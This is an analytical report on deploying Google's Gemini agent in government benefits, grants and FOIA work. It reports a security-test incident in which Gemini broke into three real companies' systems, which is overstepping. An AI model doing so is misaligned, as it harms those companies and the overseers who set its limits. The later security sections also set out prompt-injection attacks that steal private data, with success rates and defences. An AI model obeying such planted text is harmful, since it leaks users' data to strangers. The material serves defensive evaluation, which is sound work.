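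Deciding whether a cost is allowable can require judgement. Federal grant rules bar entertainment costs unless they have a specific and direct programme purpose and the award includes them. If a youth charity spends $900 on theatre tickets, the agent has to find the award, read its budget and decide whether the outing served the programme's purpose. Experienced officers might disagree on the last point, so there may be no agreed answer to test the agent against.

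Models can also go wrong when the rules do settle the answer. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested models on rules in which one exception overrides another. Frontier models correctly answered all 43 scenarios for a UK immigration rule with several simple routes to eligibility. On an invented statute with nested exceptions, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 right in March 2026. The researchers reran the seven failed scenarios ten times each and all 70 answers were wrong, so asking the model again would not have exposed the errors.

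All the errors in that first round were rejections of people or claims that met the rules. A revised prompt reduced wrong rejections from seven to four but introduced 20 wrong approvals. In a benefits office, that change would shift harm from eligible applicants to the programme's budget without making decisions more reliable.

By April the same model name gave wrong answers in only 1.5 percent of those scenarios, with no announced version change. This progress is encouraging, but an agency's test results could also get worse from one month to the next. Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, which develops a competing method, and they tested no Google models. Their stake in that method is a reason for caution about its results, but less so about the changes in the models' scores.

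Their alternative is to have a language model turn the rules into code. People test the code, and an ordinary program then applies it. *PeerCoPilot* (2025) uses a simpler version for public benefits. GPT-4 extracts facts such as age, monthly income and savings, and formulas that people wrote from official guidance determine likely eligibility. An agency might be able to do the same in Google's product, since skills can contain small programs. The formula would still give the wrong result if the model misread the income. Some rules also can't be written as formulas, such as whether a theatre trip served a grant's purpose.

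### How far the results apply to Google's product

None of these experiments tested Gemini for government services. The newest Gemini model they included was 3.1 Pro, and the product may run on a different one. Neither the 52.6 percent from the Korean study nor any other single error rate here is a reliable estimate for the product.

Across the studies, performance fell when answers depended on several jurisdictions or documents. This pattern is more likely to carry over because it appeared in tests with different models, countries and graders, and because some of its causes have little to do with the model. For example, no model can cite an agency's policy memos if the agency never connects the system that holds them.

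There is reason to expect the product to do better than the tested systems, many of which searched once, or a fixed number of times, before answering. An agent can find a reference to another document in a rule and search for that document too. Agencies in the preview could test whether Google's agent does this reliably.

Tests of cited answers and compliance checks would need realistic cases. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) uses 50 contested decisions from California's food assistance programme, each with the agency's reasons, the claimant's objection and the outcome. An agency could build a similar set from its own closed cases. Some should lack a necessary fact, to test whether the agent asks for it. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025) tests this ability by having a model question a person before predicting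 which benefits that person can get.

The size of the test also matters. If an agent makes no serious errors in 100 representative cases, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. In an office that handles 50,000 applications a year, a 3 percent rate would mean about 1,500 serious errors a year.

### Do readers check the sources?

The best argument for citations is that they speed up checking. Finding a rule may take a caseworker half an hour, while reading a cited paragraph takes a minute. Checking this way works well when the claim is narrow and the paragraph states it plainly, provided the caseworker opens the citation.

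In the user study reported in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), participants rarely interacted with references on any of the chatbots. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22 percent for hovering over a reference and 12 percent for clicking on one. Satisfaction was high even with systems whose references were less accurate.

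Citations can also persuade people who never read them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed participants chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. Trust rose when citations were present, even random ones. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but this doesn't prove that checking lowered their trust, because suspicious readers may be more likely to check. Such differences between readers are less likely to explain the effect of random citations, because the researchers chose which citations participants saw. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes earlier work in which sources also made people more confident in the answers they gave with AI help.

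These were not government employees deciding real cases. Caseworkers have professional duties and may have to defend their decisions at a hearing, which should encourage them to check a chatbot's answers, but heavy workloads discourage checking. A randomised trial mentioned in *Due Process on Hold* (2026) found that a chatbot could help benefits caseworkers answer factual questions when it was accurate. Its accuracy would matter less if caseworkers reliably caught its mistakes.

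Opening a source doesn't guarantee a quick or correct judgement either. The legal experts in the Canadian study took two to three hours to write answers to a batch of eight questions. When they later judged the documents that AI search had returned, they needed more than an hour per question on average. Zhao and colleagues had expected checking to be faster than writing the answers, but it was slower. Checking a single answer would take less time than this, because the experts were reviewing results from several search methods at once.

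A second AI system could do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and gave GPT-5 search tools to find them. GPT-5 caught 84.4 percent of the bad citations overall, but only 52.8 percent of those with the wrong page number, a detail that page-and-paragraph citations are meant to provide. Its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 55 percent. This implies that only about 41 percent of its warnings were correct, so an employee checking them would spend much of the time on good citations.

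Reviewers need a different kind of help to spot rules missing from an answer. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) takes the sensible approach of showing reviewers possible omissions as well as unsupported claims. For a policy question, the agent could list the manuals and memos it searched, their dates and any cross-references it did not follow. A caseworker who remembers last month's memo could then see that it isn't on the list.

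## Tests of records search and redaction

A FOIA office has to decide whether a record is responsive, meaning that it falls within the request, and whether the law allows the agency to withhold any of it. Mistakes in these two decisions harm different people. When a search misses a record, the requester doesn't receive it and will probably never learn that it existed, whereas a reviewer who fails to redact a diagnosis harms the patient.

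False alarms also have different consequences in search and redaction. An irrelevant file in the search results takes an employee a few minutes to review, but an unnecessary redaction, unless someone removes it, withholds information that the agency owes the public. A single accuracy figure for a product that does both jobs would be of little use.

### Estimating what a search missed

Suppose 200 of an agency's 10,000 files are responsive to a request. A system returns 250 files, and 180 of them are responsive. Its recall is 180/200, or 90 percent, and its precision is 180/250, or 72 percent. Staff have to set aside 70 irrelevant files, and 20 responsive ones remain among the 9,750 the system did not return.

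In a real request, the office doesn't know that there are 200 responsive files, so it has to estimate how many the search missed. It can have someone read a random sample of the discarded files. A sample of 1,000 would contain about two responsive files, or 0.2 percent, which implies about 20 missed files among the 9,750 discarded.

That estimate is rough, because a count of two could easily have been zero or five. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 missed files to about 70, so the true recall could be between 72 and 99 percent. With a smaller sample of 200 discarded files, the office would find no responsive ones about two times in three, and might conclude that the search had missed nothing.

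The check also takes four times as much reading as the search results. An agency in Google's preview could check a handful of requests this way, though no office could check them all.

### Why 98 percent may not be enough for redaction

Suppose the agency must withhold 1,000 items, spread evenly over 100 documents. A system that catches 98 percent of them misses 20. If the misses are random, a document with ten such items has an 82 percent chance (0.98¹⁰) of being fully redacted, so about 18 of the 100 documents would contain at least one missed item. An officer who approved the system's marks without reading the rest of the text would release all 18 with those items visible.

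The office could tell the system to mark anything doubtful. It might then mark 1,400 items and catch 990 of the 1,000. Ten items would still get out, and 410 passages that the public has a right to see would be blacked out. The officer is supposed to restore those passages but has little incentive to, since a leaked Social Security number can become a scandal, while an excessive redaction usually comes to light only if the requester appeals. Baron, Sayed and Oard (2020), in *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records*, describe the same preference among FOIA reviewers, who care much more about finding all the exempt text than about limiting the number of flagged passages.

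### Generative AI and older search software

Lawyers face a similar search problem when they have to hand over documents in a lawsuit. For well over a decade they have used technology-assisted review, in which people label some documents as responsive or not and software learns from those labels to rank the rest. Some FOIA offices also have these tools. Customs and Border Protection uses RelativityOne, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security plans to add more AI to FOIA processing*.

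In the most useful recent comparison, the law firm Redgrave ran two Relativity tools, one using generative AI and the other using older machine learning, on 45,004 documents from an archive about the opioid industry. An expert read a random sample of 1,000 documents and judged 73 responsive. Measured against the expert's judgments, the generative tool had 87.7 percent recall and 28.6 percent precision, while the older tool had 64.4 percent recall and 39.2 percent precision.

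That looks like a clear win for generative AI on recall. But Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and found that Redgrave had measured the tools at different stages. The older process counted a document only if the software found it and junior contract lawyers then agreed that it was responsive. The generative tool's choices counted without any such check. Recall looks quite different when both tools face the same conditions:

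| Who makes the final decision | Generative AI | Older machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| The software alone | 88% | 97.2% |
| Contract lawyers, after the software | 59.5% | 64% |

The older tool's 97.2 percent recall is less impressive because it put forward 34,409 of the 45,004 documents for review. The generative tool has a real advantage because it found nearly as many relevant documents while selecting only about 10,000, an estimate based on its recall and precision.

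Other old methods could match the generative tool, though. Cormack and Grossman trained a program on the contract lawyers' decisions about 2,000 documents, and its results were within the margin of error of the generative tool's. Once the text had been converted to numbers, training and running the program took eight seconds on ordinary hardware. Cormack and Grossman developed this method, so they are not neutral judges, and the comparison covers only one lawsuit and one set of prompts. Still, an agency should try a method like this alongside Google's agent before deciding that it needs the agent for search.

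Adding a check by the contract lawyers cut the generative tool's recall from 88 to 59.5 percent, because they rejected many documents that the expert would have kept. Google's promise that employees will review the agent's work is reassuring for redaction, where a second reader can catch an exposed name, but in a search a second reader can also discard relevant documents.

### How often reviewers disagree

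The contract lawyers rejected 34 percent of the documents that the expert called responsive, and the expert rejected 61 percent of those that the lawyers called responsive. Disagreement on this scale is common, so it does not by itself show that the lawyers were careless. A standard measure of agreement is overlap, the number of documents that both reviewers mark as responsive divided by the number that at least one of them marks. If two reviewers each mark 100 documents and agree on 50, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33.

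The expert and the contract lawyers had an overlap of 0.322. Cormack and Grossman list earlier studies in which pairs of professional reviewers or review teams had overlaps between 0.158 and 0.350. A state archivist who judged the same records twice was not fully consistent either, with an overlap of 0.642 between the two rounds of decisions about which records to restrict.

Two lawyers with FOIA expertise agreed more often when they reviewed White House papers for Baron and colleagues. They judged whether each of 447 paragraphs was exempt and disagreed on 75, or 17 percent. One lawyer marked 166 paragraphs exempt and the other marked 229. Many of the disputed paragraphs were in talking points for officials about to announce a policy, and judges have also disagreed about whether such notes are exempt. The lawyers later settled every dispute by discussion, which an office with a backlog rarely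 has time for.

So if Google's agent matched an agency's past decisions 85 percent of the time, that figure would be hard to interpret on its own. The other 15 percent might include serious mistakes by the agent, cases where the agent was right and the agency wrong, and passages on which two competent lawyers would differ. Someone would have to read the disagreements to tell which were which.

### Deliberative material, from 2020 to 2026

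The best-studied exemption is the part of Exemption 5 that protects the deliberative process. It covers text that is both predecisional (it came before a decision) and deliberative (it gives opinions or advice, not just facts). It is meant to let officials argue frankly before they choose a policy.

Researchers cannot easily get the records that agencies withhold, so Baron and colleagues used papers from the Clinton White House, mostly from the files of Elena Kagan, then a policy adviser. These papers contain the kind of advice that an agency would withhold, but are now public. Lawyers labelled more than 2,700 paragraphs, and the researchers trained several simple programs to predict the labels.

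When a program was trained on one reviewer's labels and tested on more papers from the same official, the best F1 scores (recall and precision combined) were between about 70 and 83 percent. Scores fell sharply on another official's papers. No program trained on Kagan's files reached 60 percent on those of Cynthia Rice, another White House adviser, even when the same lawyer had labelled both. Some of the remaining performance came from recognising email headers and signature blocks, which reviewers would not need help finding. Without them, no program in the tests across officials or reviewers did better than marking every paragraph as exempt.

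A keyword search did even worse, finding only about 30 percent of the exempt paragraphs. One of the lawyers chose the search terms, such as "recommendation", "proposal" and "candid", but people evidently often give advice without using the words a lawyer expects.

A change of official should affect language models less, because they can attempt the task without training on anybody's files. In *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, Larooij and Graus (2026) tested two of them on 4,502 sentences from the same White House papers. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.5 9B, an open model small enough to run on an agency's own computer. Another team had labelled 29 percent of the sentences as always deliberative. Larooij and Graus compared the two models' results with the published scores of BERT, an early language model that the other team had trained on these sentences.

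| Model and method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on the collection | 71% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, simple question | 46% | 71% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, with reasoning steps and difficult examples | 80% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, simple question | 81% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with difficult examples | 64% | 65% |

With the simple question, Gemini found about 1,040 of the 1,291 deliberative sentences and missed about 250. It also wrongly marked about 840 other sentences as deliberative, roughly a quarter of those that were not. An officer who accepted its proposals would have released a good deal of confidential advice while withholding much factual material.

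When Larooij and Graus added five difficult examples to the prompt, Gemini made fewer false marks, but its recall dropped by 17 points. The same examples helped Qwen. An agency that edits a redaction skill to stop one kind of false mark could therefore, without noticing, make the agent miss more exempt text, so it should rerun its tests after each edit.

Adding AI reviewers did not help either. Larooij and Graus had a second copy of the model check each decision and a third settle disagreements. Qwen's recall in its best configuration fell from 80 to 46 percent because the checkers overruled too many correct marks. Gemini's recall fell only slightly. A demonstration in which several agents check each other's work is therefore not evidence of greater accuracy.

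These results probably understate what current models can do. Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from 2025, and Google's product may run on a much stronger model. But the papers and labels are public, so the models may have been trained on them. The test also left out some of the hardest parts of the job.

### What the page does not show

The labels in the Larooij and Graus test apply to each sentence on its own, which makes the task simpler to score. The models could do much of the task by recognising writing style. Of the deliberative sentences that every method got right, 85 percent contained a word such as "I" or "we" and 75 percent contained a verb such as "could" or "should". Of the factual sentences that every method got right, 35 percent contained such a word and 17 percent such a verb.

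Phrasing of this kind is good evidence that somebody is giving an opinion, but it does little to show that the decision was still open or that the agency never adopted the advice as its official reasoning. Baron and colleagues also simplified the legal question. A FOIA officer has to consider whether a document is final and whether its release would foreseeably harm the interests that the exemption protects, but their reviewers treated final documents as drafts and did not consider harm.

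Identity numbers are the easiest to redact because they have fixed formats. Names are also easy to find, but it is harder to decide which ones to redact. Normally, the name of a patient in a complaint is private and the name of the senior official who answered it is not. A tool that blacked out every name would have perfect recall, but it would also hide who made the agency's decisions.

There seems to be no comparable public test for law-enforcement records. Whether a witness's statement is exempt may depend on whether the case is still open, whether the witness was promised confidentiality, and what the agency has already released. An agent might find some of this information through its connectors, but a test would need the whole case file, and agencies have good reasons not to publish case files. Baron and colleagues mention a British collection of 3,801 government documents, 502 of them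 sensitive, that its owners cannot share for the same reasons.

Leaked records offer one way around the problem. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification (2026)* uses more than 100,000 diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks published, with the secrecy labels officials attached when writing them. Researchers can use these cables to test whether software predicts an official's label, but a cable that was secret when it was written may be harmless ten years later, when a historian asks for it.

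For now, it would be reasonable to trust software more with redacting identity numbers than with redacting internal advice, and not to assume it can handle law-enforcement material until tests show that it can. The National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) seems to be taking a similar approach. Its planned FOIA pilot covers finding records and redacting personal data, but has no start date yet.

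### What agencies have measured

In 2020 Baron and colleagues knew of no federal agency that used machine learning to find requested records or exempt passages. By 2024, 18.6 percent of agencies subject to FOIA used AI or machine learning to help find records, while 77.7 percent did not, according to OGIS (2025). For MuckRock's *Two years of government reports hint at future of AI in FOIA*, volunteers from the requesters' side read more than a hundred agency reports from 2023 and 2024 and found that some FOIA offices were testing AI and many more were using, or planning to use, the machine learning built into document search tools.

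The use of AI for FOIA work has since spread. *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover* (Yildirim, 2026) summarised a September Washington Post investigation, which found that Customs and Border Protection was acquiring a Google AI tool for FOIA work, the Interior Department was using Microsoft's tools and the Justice Department was using Veritone's. The article did not name the Google tool and appeared three weeks before Google announced Gemini for government services.

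Measured results are much rarer. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has published the most detailed ones in its *SI FOIA Pilot Overview*. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the department's name for the technology.) The trade press reported on the test at the end of November in *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches ‘radical transparency’ website* (Robles, 2026).

These results may not come from Google's product, even though HHS is also in Google's preview. The overview names no supplier, and Yildirim reported that HHS was developing its own tool, called FRED, with an unnamed contractor.

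In the main test, the system processed 13,089 pages in just over eight hours and applied 148,813 redactions. HHS states that records submitted for its review had an error rate below 5 percent, and that the pages people checked contained no unredacted names, personal addresses or identifying numbers.

The speed is impressive and there is no reason to doubt it, but the accuracy figures are much harder to interpret. HHS does not define an error, so the 5 percent could refer to missed items, wrong redactions or whole documents. If it means the share of redactions that were wrong, up to about 7,400 of the 148,813 were mistakes. HHS also does not say how many pages people checked. If they checked 300 and found no missed redactions, as many as 1 percent of all pages, or about 130, could still contain one.

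The overview gives no rate of over-redaction. The system made more than 11 redactions per page on average, which may be right for medical complaints but would be alarming for policy memos. Finding no exposed names is a good result only if the system also left most of the releasable text visible, since redacting every page in full would also expose no names.

Human review would also take up much of the time saved. HHS says its analysts review and approve every suggestion. At two seconds each, reviewing 148,813 redactions would take one person about 83 hours, or ten working days, not counting time to read the unmarked text. Either the full job took far longer than eight hours or the analysts did not look at each redaction separately. They could reasonably have approved some in groups, such as every appearance of the same phone number.

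HHS reports similar speeds elsewhere, including 44,811 pages in a little over 19 hours. A spreadsheet of 17,457 cells took two and a half minutes, but one of 231,457 cells took "a few days". At the first spreadsheet's rate, the larger one would have taken about half an hour. Long narratives in some cells may explain the gap, but the fastest example is still a poor basis for planning an agency's workload.

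HHS could answer most of these questions by publishing the number of pages checked, how it chose them, and the number of missed and unnecessary redactions for each exemption. The department deserves some credit for publishing any numbers, since neither Google nor the other agencies named here appear to have released comparable ones.

### Accuracy, and whether to tell the requester

FOIA staff generally want this kind of help. The FOIA Advisory Committee's *2024-2026 Volume and Frequency Subcommittee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) describes a survey of 193 current and recent FOIA professionals, carried out from January to March. When the subcommittee asked how to manage overly burdensome requests, the most common answer was better technology, and participants wanted AI to assist with review and redaction. One participant cautioned that not every available tool is one an office "should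 be using". The survey did not test any software, so it doesn't show how accurate these tools are.

Requesters' advocates are more worried, particularly about redaction. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told FedScoop that AI might help find documents an agency would otherwise miss, but that redaction is a legal question that AI is not ready to handle. The experiments broadly support this distinction, although those on redaction used models that are now old.

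In the same article, Abigail Kunkler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued that agencies already redact too much, so AI trained on their past responses will almost certainly do so too. This is a serious risk for a system that learns from an agency's files, or for a skill that uses old redactions as examples. It applies less directly to a general model given only the text of the law. But Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly marked a quarter of the non-deliberative sentences without any examples from an agency, so avoiding old redactions would not be enough to prevent the problem.

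David Cuillier, a FOIA expert at the University of Florida, warned in the Washington Post investigation that AI could become "a very powerful tool for secrecy", as Yildirim reported. The risk includes deliberate over-redaction as well as mistakes. An official who wants to hide something can already over-redact by hand, but doing so across 40,000 pages takes a large staff. An agent could do it after a change to one sentence in a skill.

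In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier*, Adam Marshall, who has litigated records requests for journalists for more than a decade, considers AI low-risk for acknowledging requests, answering questions about their status and removing duplicates, but high-risk for core legal decisions. He also wants agencies to test whether a tool gets more non-exempt information to the public faster. That is a better test than pages per hour, because a tool that processes 13,000 pages in a day but redacts most of them has not helped the requester.

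Officials agree less about disclosure, or at least discuss it less. In 2024 a subcommittee on which Marshall served asked the Justice Department to issue guidance on AI in FOIA work, and by September 2026 the department had not done so. The July final draft of the FOIA Advisory Committee's *Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) makes 11 recommendations about matters such as funding, staffing and a specialised FOIA court. None would require an agency to tell requesters that it used AI. This probably reflects the committee's focus on overworked offices more than opposition to disclosure.

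The Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *Study* summarises a proposal by Ronald Capaldi for algorithmic audits and public explanations of how agencies use AI on requests. Capaldi also calls for clarifying FOIA's trade-secret exemption so that agencies cannot use it to hide a contractor's procedures. Without that clarification, an agency might black out the instructions when a requester asks for the text of a redaction skill.

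Public inventories of government AI may not fully describe what a tool can do. Homeland Security's inventory describes RelativityOne as a tool for retrieving knowledge, but according to an internal privacy document, it can also learn from reviewers and "independently" mark records as relevant or not. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute told FedScoop that the inventory leaves out the ability most likely to trigger a stricter review.

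A requester who suspects that a search missed the contracting director's emails needs to know which systems the agent searched, what terms it used, and whether a person checked any of the discarded files. A general notice that the agency "may use AI" would not help much. *AI Meets FOIA Law* (Coyle, 2026) proposes that AI systems provide such details about their searches and produce a Vaughn index, a list that gives the exemption for each withheld passage. Agencies normally prepare this index only when a requester sues. An agent that already proposes an exemption for every redaction could draft one with little extra work.

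The draft would also need a human check. HHS says that its system provides reasoning for every decision, but Larooij and Graus warn that language models can give plausible explanations that are wrong. A model might mark a paragraph because it contains "we should" and then write a convincing explanation that the decision was still pending, when the agency had made it months earlier. The index should therefore give the reason that the officer accepted after checking when the decision was made.

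## Security tests of agents connected to office data

Unlike the Clinton White House papers, which were not written to fool an AI agent, some of the messages an agent reads in a working office may come from strangers who want it to do things its user never asked for. The agent reads them while signed in to an account that can open thousands of other files.

### Permission mistakes become easier to find

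An agent can show employees files that an office left open to all staff by mistake, such as the forgotten personnel folder mentioned earlier, even when they aren't looking for them. For example, a benefits worker who asks when a client's payment will arrive might also be given the client's account number, because the agent found it in a spreadsheet that a colleague had shared too widely.

An agent with access to several systems can also reveal sensitive information by combining files that are harmless separately. A leave calendar, a parking log and a list of hearing dates might together identify the employee who is giving evidence against a manager. No permission setting on any one of those files would prevent that.

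An agency can reduce the first problem before it connects anything by listing the files that all staff can open, starting with personnel, medical and investigation records. This would be worth doing even without an agent.

### How prompt injection works

Prompt injection means planting text in a document or message so that a model mistakes it for an instruction. For example, a requester's FOIA letter might include a sentence asking any AI software to add a lemon cake recipe to its reply. If an officer asks the agent to summarise the letter and the summary ends with a recipe, the injection has worked. The recipe is harmless, but it shows that a stranger can change what the agent does for the officer.

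Conventional programs can usually keep commands and data apart. A language model receives the officer's request and the requester's letter as one stretch of text and has to work out which parts to obey. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, says that current models do this imperfectly and that better training alone cannot fully solve the problem.

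To steal data this way, an attacker needs an agent that can access private information, reads the attacker's text and can send information out. A company can refuse mail from unknown senders, but a public agency has to read requests, applications and bids from almost anyone. The agency therefore has more control over what its agent can open and send than over what strangers write.

### Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini

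Shi and colleagues gave Gemini two ordinary office tasks, summarising the latest email and a calendar invitation. The earlier conversation contained a private item, such as a passport number, and the email or invitation contained planted text. An attack counted as successful only if Gemini sent the private item to the attacker, by email or through a shared calendar event.

Automated programs wrote the attacks and improved them by trial and error. Against Gemini 2.0 with no defences, at least one method succeeded in more than 70 percent of test conversations in every setting, and a highly successful attack cost less than $10 to develop. DeepMind then trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of attacks and correct responses. The programs attacked the new model afresh, with these success rates for stealing a passport number:

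| Task and attack method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Email, first plain-language method | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, second plain-language method | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, random characters | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, first plain-language method | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, second plain-language method | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, random characters | 98.6% | 0% |

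The attacks' average success rate fell from 89 to 42 percent, a real improvement. But an attacker can choose the best method, which still worked about half the time on email and nearly every time on the calendar. DeepMind's training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool. A comparison of only two tools is limited evidence, but it suggests that the protection may be weaker for software that wasn't in the training, such as an old state licensing system behind a custom connector.

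The results depended heavily on the test method. When Shi and colleagues reused a set of attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92 percent on that model to 18 percent on the new one. They point out that they would have overestimated the new model's security if they had relied on this test alone. An agency that tests Google's product with a published list of attacks will probably overestimate its security too.

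Adding a reminder not to disclose private information after the retrieved text cut the success rate of the best calendar attack on Gemini 2.5 from 94.6 to 6.2 percent. That rate is still high if an attacker can try repeatedly. If the same message reached 50 employees' agents and each had an independent 6.2 percent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be about 96 percent.

The reminder can also hinder legitimate work, since a caseworker may have a good reason to send an applicant's details to another office. The training seems to have had less of a downside. Shi and colleagues found no noticeable loss of general ability, and Gemini 2.5 matched other leading models in a public ranking, though that ranking doesn't measure how well a model processes grant files.

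These results come from 2025 tests of the model without the extra safeguards in Google's products. The tests also assumed that the agent always retrieved the planted text. Current success rates against Gemini for government services could be much lower, but Google does not appear to have published any.

### Newer models and the cost of defences

Newer models still fail some of these tests. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) connected an agent called OpenClaw to working test accounts for email, chat and files, and ran 169 attacks on it with each of five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Between 10.7 and 29.6 percent of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

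All 15 group-chat attacks succeeded against every model, and they made up most of the roughly 18 successes against the most resistant one. The agent trusted messages from unverified chat members too much. An agency should therefore test each connector separately, because an agent can score well overall and still fail every test on one channel.

*INFUSE* (2026) reports that, on average across 19 models, 19.6 percent of attacked runs ended in a compromise. The rate was 41.9 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview, a small Google model, which gives agencies another reason to ask which model they are buying. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a rate of 8.4 percent, but its score for completing the user's task fell from 75.0 to 52.6 percent under attack. A hostile letter could therefore disrupt an office's work even if no data was stolen.

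Some attacks contain no instructions. For example, a charity's expense report might falsely state that the agency approved a purchase in March. If the agent accepts this and marks the cost as allowable, the charity has made a decision that only the agency can make. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) counts such a claim as prompt injection because its source has no authority over the decision. By contrast, a false statement about the charity's own activities would be ordinary misinformation.

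Their benchmark has 90 cases, including some with a company's internal office assistant, and five models, none of them Gemini. The averages show how differently defences can affect security and usefulness:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Repeat the user's request after each retrieved result | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| Detect and remove suspicious text | 6.6% | 98.0% |
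| Check each action against a policy written for the task | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| Let only trusted data determine details such as recipients and amounts | 1.3% | 13.3% |

The last defence blocked nearly all the attacks, but it also blocked most of the agent's legitimate work. Removing suspicious text was the best compromise. It cut the success rate of attacks on the agent's goal to 2.4 percent, but false claims about the current facts still succeeded 12.1 percent of the time. Such claims are hard to filter because they look like the ordinary contents of an expense report.

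In every case, the user had already specified what should settle the disputed point, often by naming a record. An agency should write "check approvals only in the grants system" into a skill, but these results suggest the agent would sometimes accept the charity's word anyway. It would be safer for ordinary software to fetch the approval from the grants system and ignore any claim about it in the report.

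Some defences disrupt normal work less. In the LivePI experiment, a text filter combined with a check on each proposed action stopped all the tested attacks on one model and interrupted only 1 percent of 899 harmless actions. Its designers built this defence for that test and warn that the result is not a general guarantee. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) describes a defence in which a model extracts the needed data from each tool result, but this step caused more mistakes when there was no attack.

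### Flaws that researchers found in Gemini

The most relevant flaw affected Gemini Enterprise, the platform on which the new government product appears to run. The security company Noma found that text planted in a shared document, email or calendar invitation could trigger an attack when an employee made a routine search, even if the employee clicked on nothing. SC Media's *Google addresses 'GeminiJack' exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* reported that the attack, which Noma called GeminiJack, could have exposed emails, calendars and documents.

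Google confirmed Noma's account to the trade site SecurityWeek. Google separated Gemini Enterprise from Vertex AI Search, another affected product, and changed how both retrieve and index documents, according to Expert Insights' *GeminiJack Flaw Shows How A Single Poisoned Workspace File Could Hijack Enterprise*. SecurityWeek dates Noma's report to May 2025, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* gives June. The full fix came in the weeks before Noma published its findings in December 2025, so the flaw probably remained at least partly open for several months.

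Other researchers found similar problems:

- In September 2025, researchers disclosed three flaws in other Gemini products that put saved personal information and location data at risk. Google patched them, according to the OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerabilities Exposed Users to Data Theft Risks* (2025). Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* explains that one of them got around restrictions Google had already placed on other ways of sending data out.
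- In January 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the security company Miggo had used a calendar invitation to make Gemini write summaries of private meetings into a new event. In some company set-ups, the attacker could read that event. Google confirmed and mitigated the flaw, which closely resembles the calendar attack that DeepMind had tested in 2025.
- A flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce assistant exposed customer records, as TechNadu noted. Google's product connects to Salesforce too, though that doesn't mean it has the same flaw.

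There seem to be no reports of criminals using GeminiJack before Google fixed it. Outside researchers look for these flaws and Google repairs them, which is reassuring. But an agency can't learn from disclosures how many flaws remain, and a product with no published flaws may simply have had less scrutiny.

### The Gemini testing incident

In September 2026 Google confirmed that Gemini had entered the protected systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reported that the model guessed a password in one run and used login details exposed online in two others. The testing company, Irregular, had invented a target whose name matched a real internet domain and had left internet access on by mistake. Google said that Gemini caused no damage and stopped once it determined that the companies were real.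 *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reported that the model retrieved no information.

Irregular's exercise called for breaking into systems. An office agent has no such task and normally reaches data through connectors an administrator has set up, so the incident is poor evidence of how often Gemini would misbehave in a records office. The mistake about boundaries could still happen there. An agency should therefore enforce the limits of an agent's access through its accounts and network rather than rely on the model to identify them.

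### Which of Google's controls address which risks

| Control | What it helps prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agency-held encryption keys and a chosen storage region | Outsiders reading stolen copies, or storage in the wrong country | Misuse of anything the agent may read |
| The employee's own permissions | Access to files the employee cannot open | Exposure of anything the employee can open, even by mistake |
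| Read-only connectors | Changed or deleted records | Wrong answers, and leaks through other connectors |
| Confirmation before sending or sharing | Data leaving without the employee's knowledge | Approval by an employee who doesn't look |
| Data-loss rules and sensitivity labels | Leaks of labelled or recognisable data | Leaks of unlabelled prose, such as a remark about surgery |
| A second model that checks each action | Actions the user did not request | A false amount in an action the user did request |
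| Audit logs | Misuse that continues unnoticed | The first incident |

Encryption and data residency are useful, but they address a different threat from planted instructions, which exploit access the agent is supposed to have. A customer that held its own encryption keys would probably still have been vulnerable to GeminiJack.

In November 2026 Google announced new controls for agents that use Gmail, Drive and its other office programs (Thota and Calder, *Deploying agents safely in your enterprise*, 2026). An agent can write a draft or summary by itself, but the user must confirm before it sends an email, changes who can open a Drive file or makes bulk edits, according to GameBusiness.jp's *GmailやDriveを操作するAIは「専用の入り口」経由が必須に、Googleがメール送信や共有変更に人の確認を挟む仕組みを一般提供* (2026). The software also checks each action against the organisation's permissions, data-loss rules and labels.

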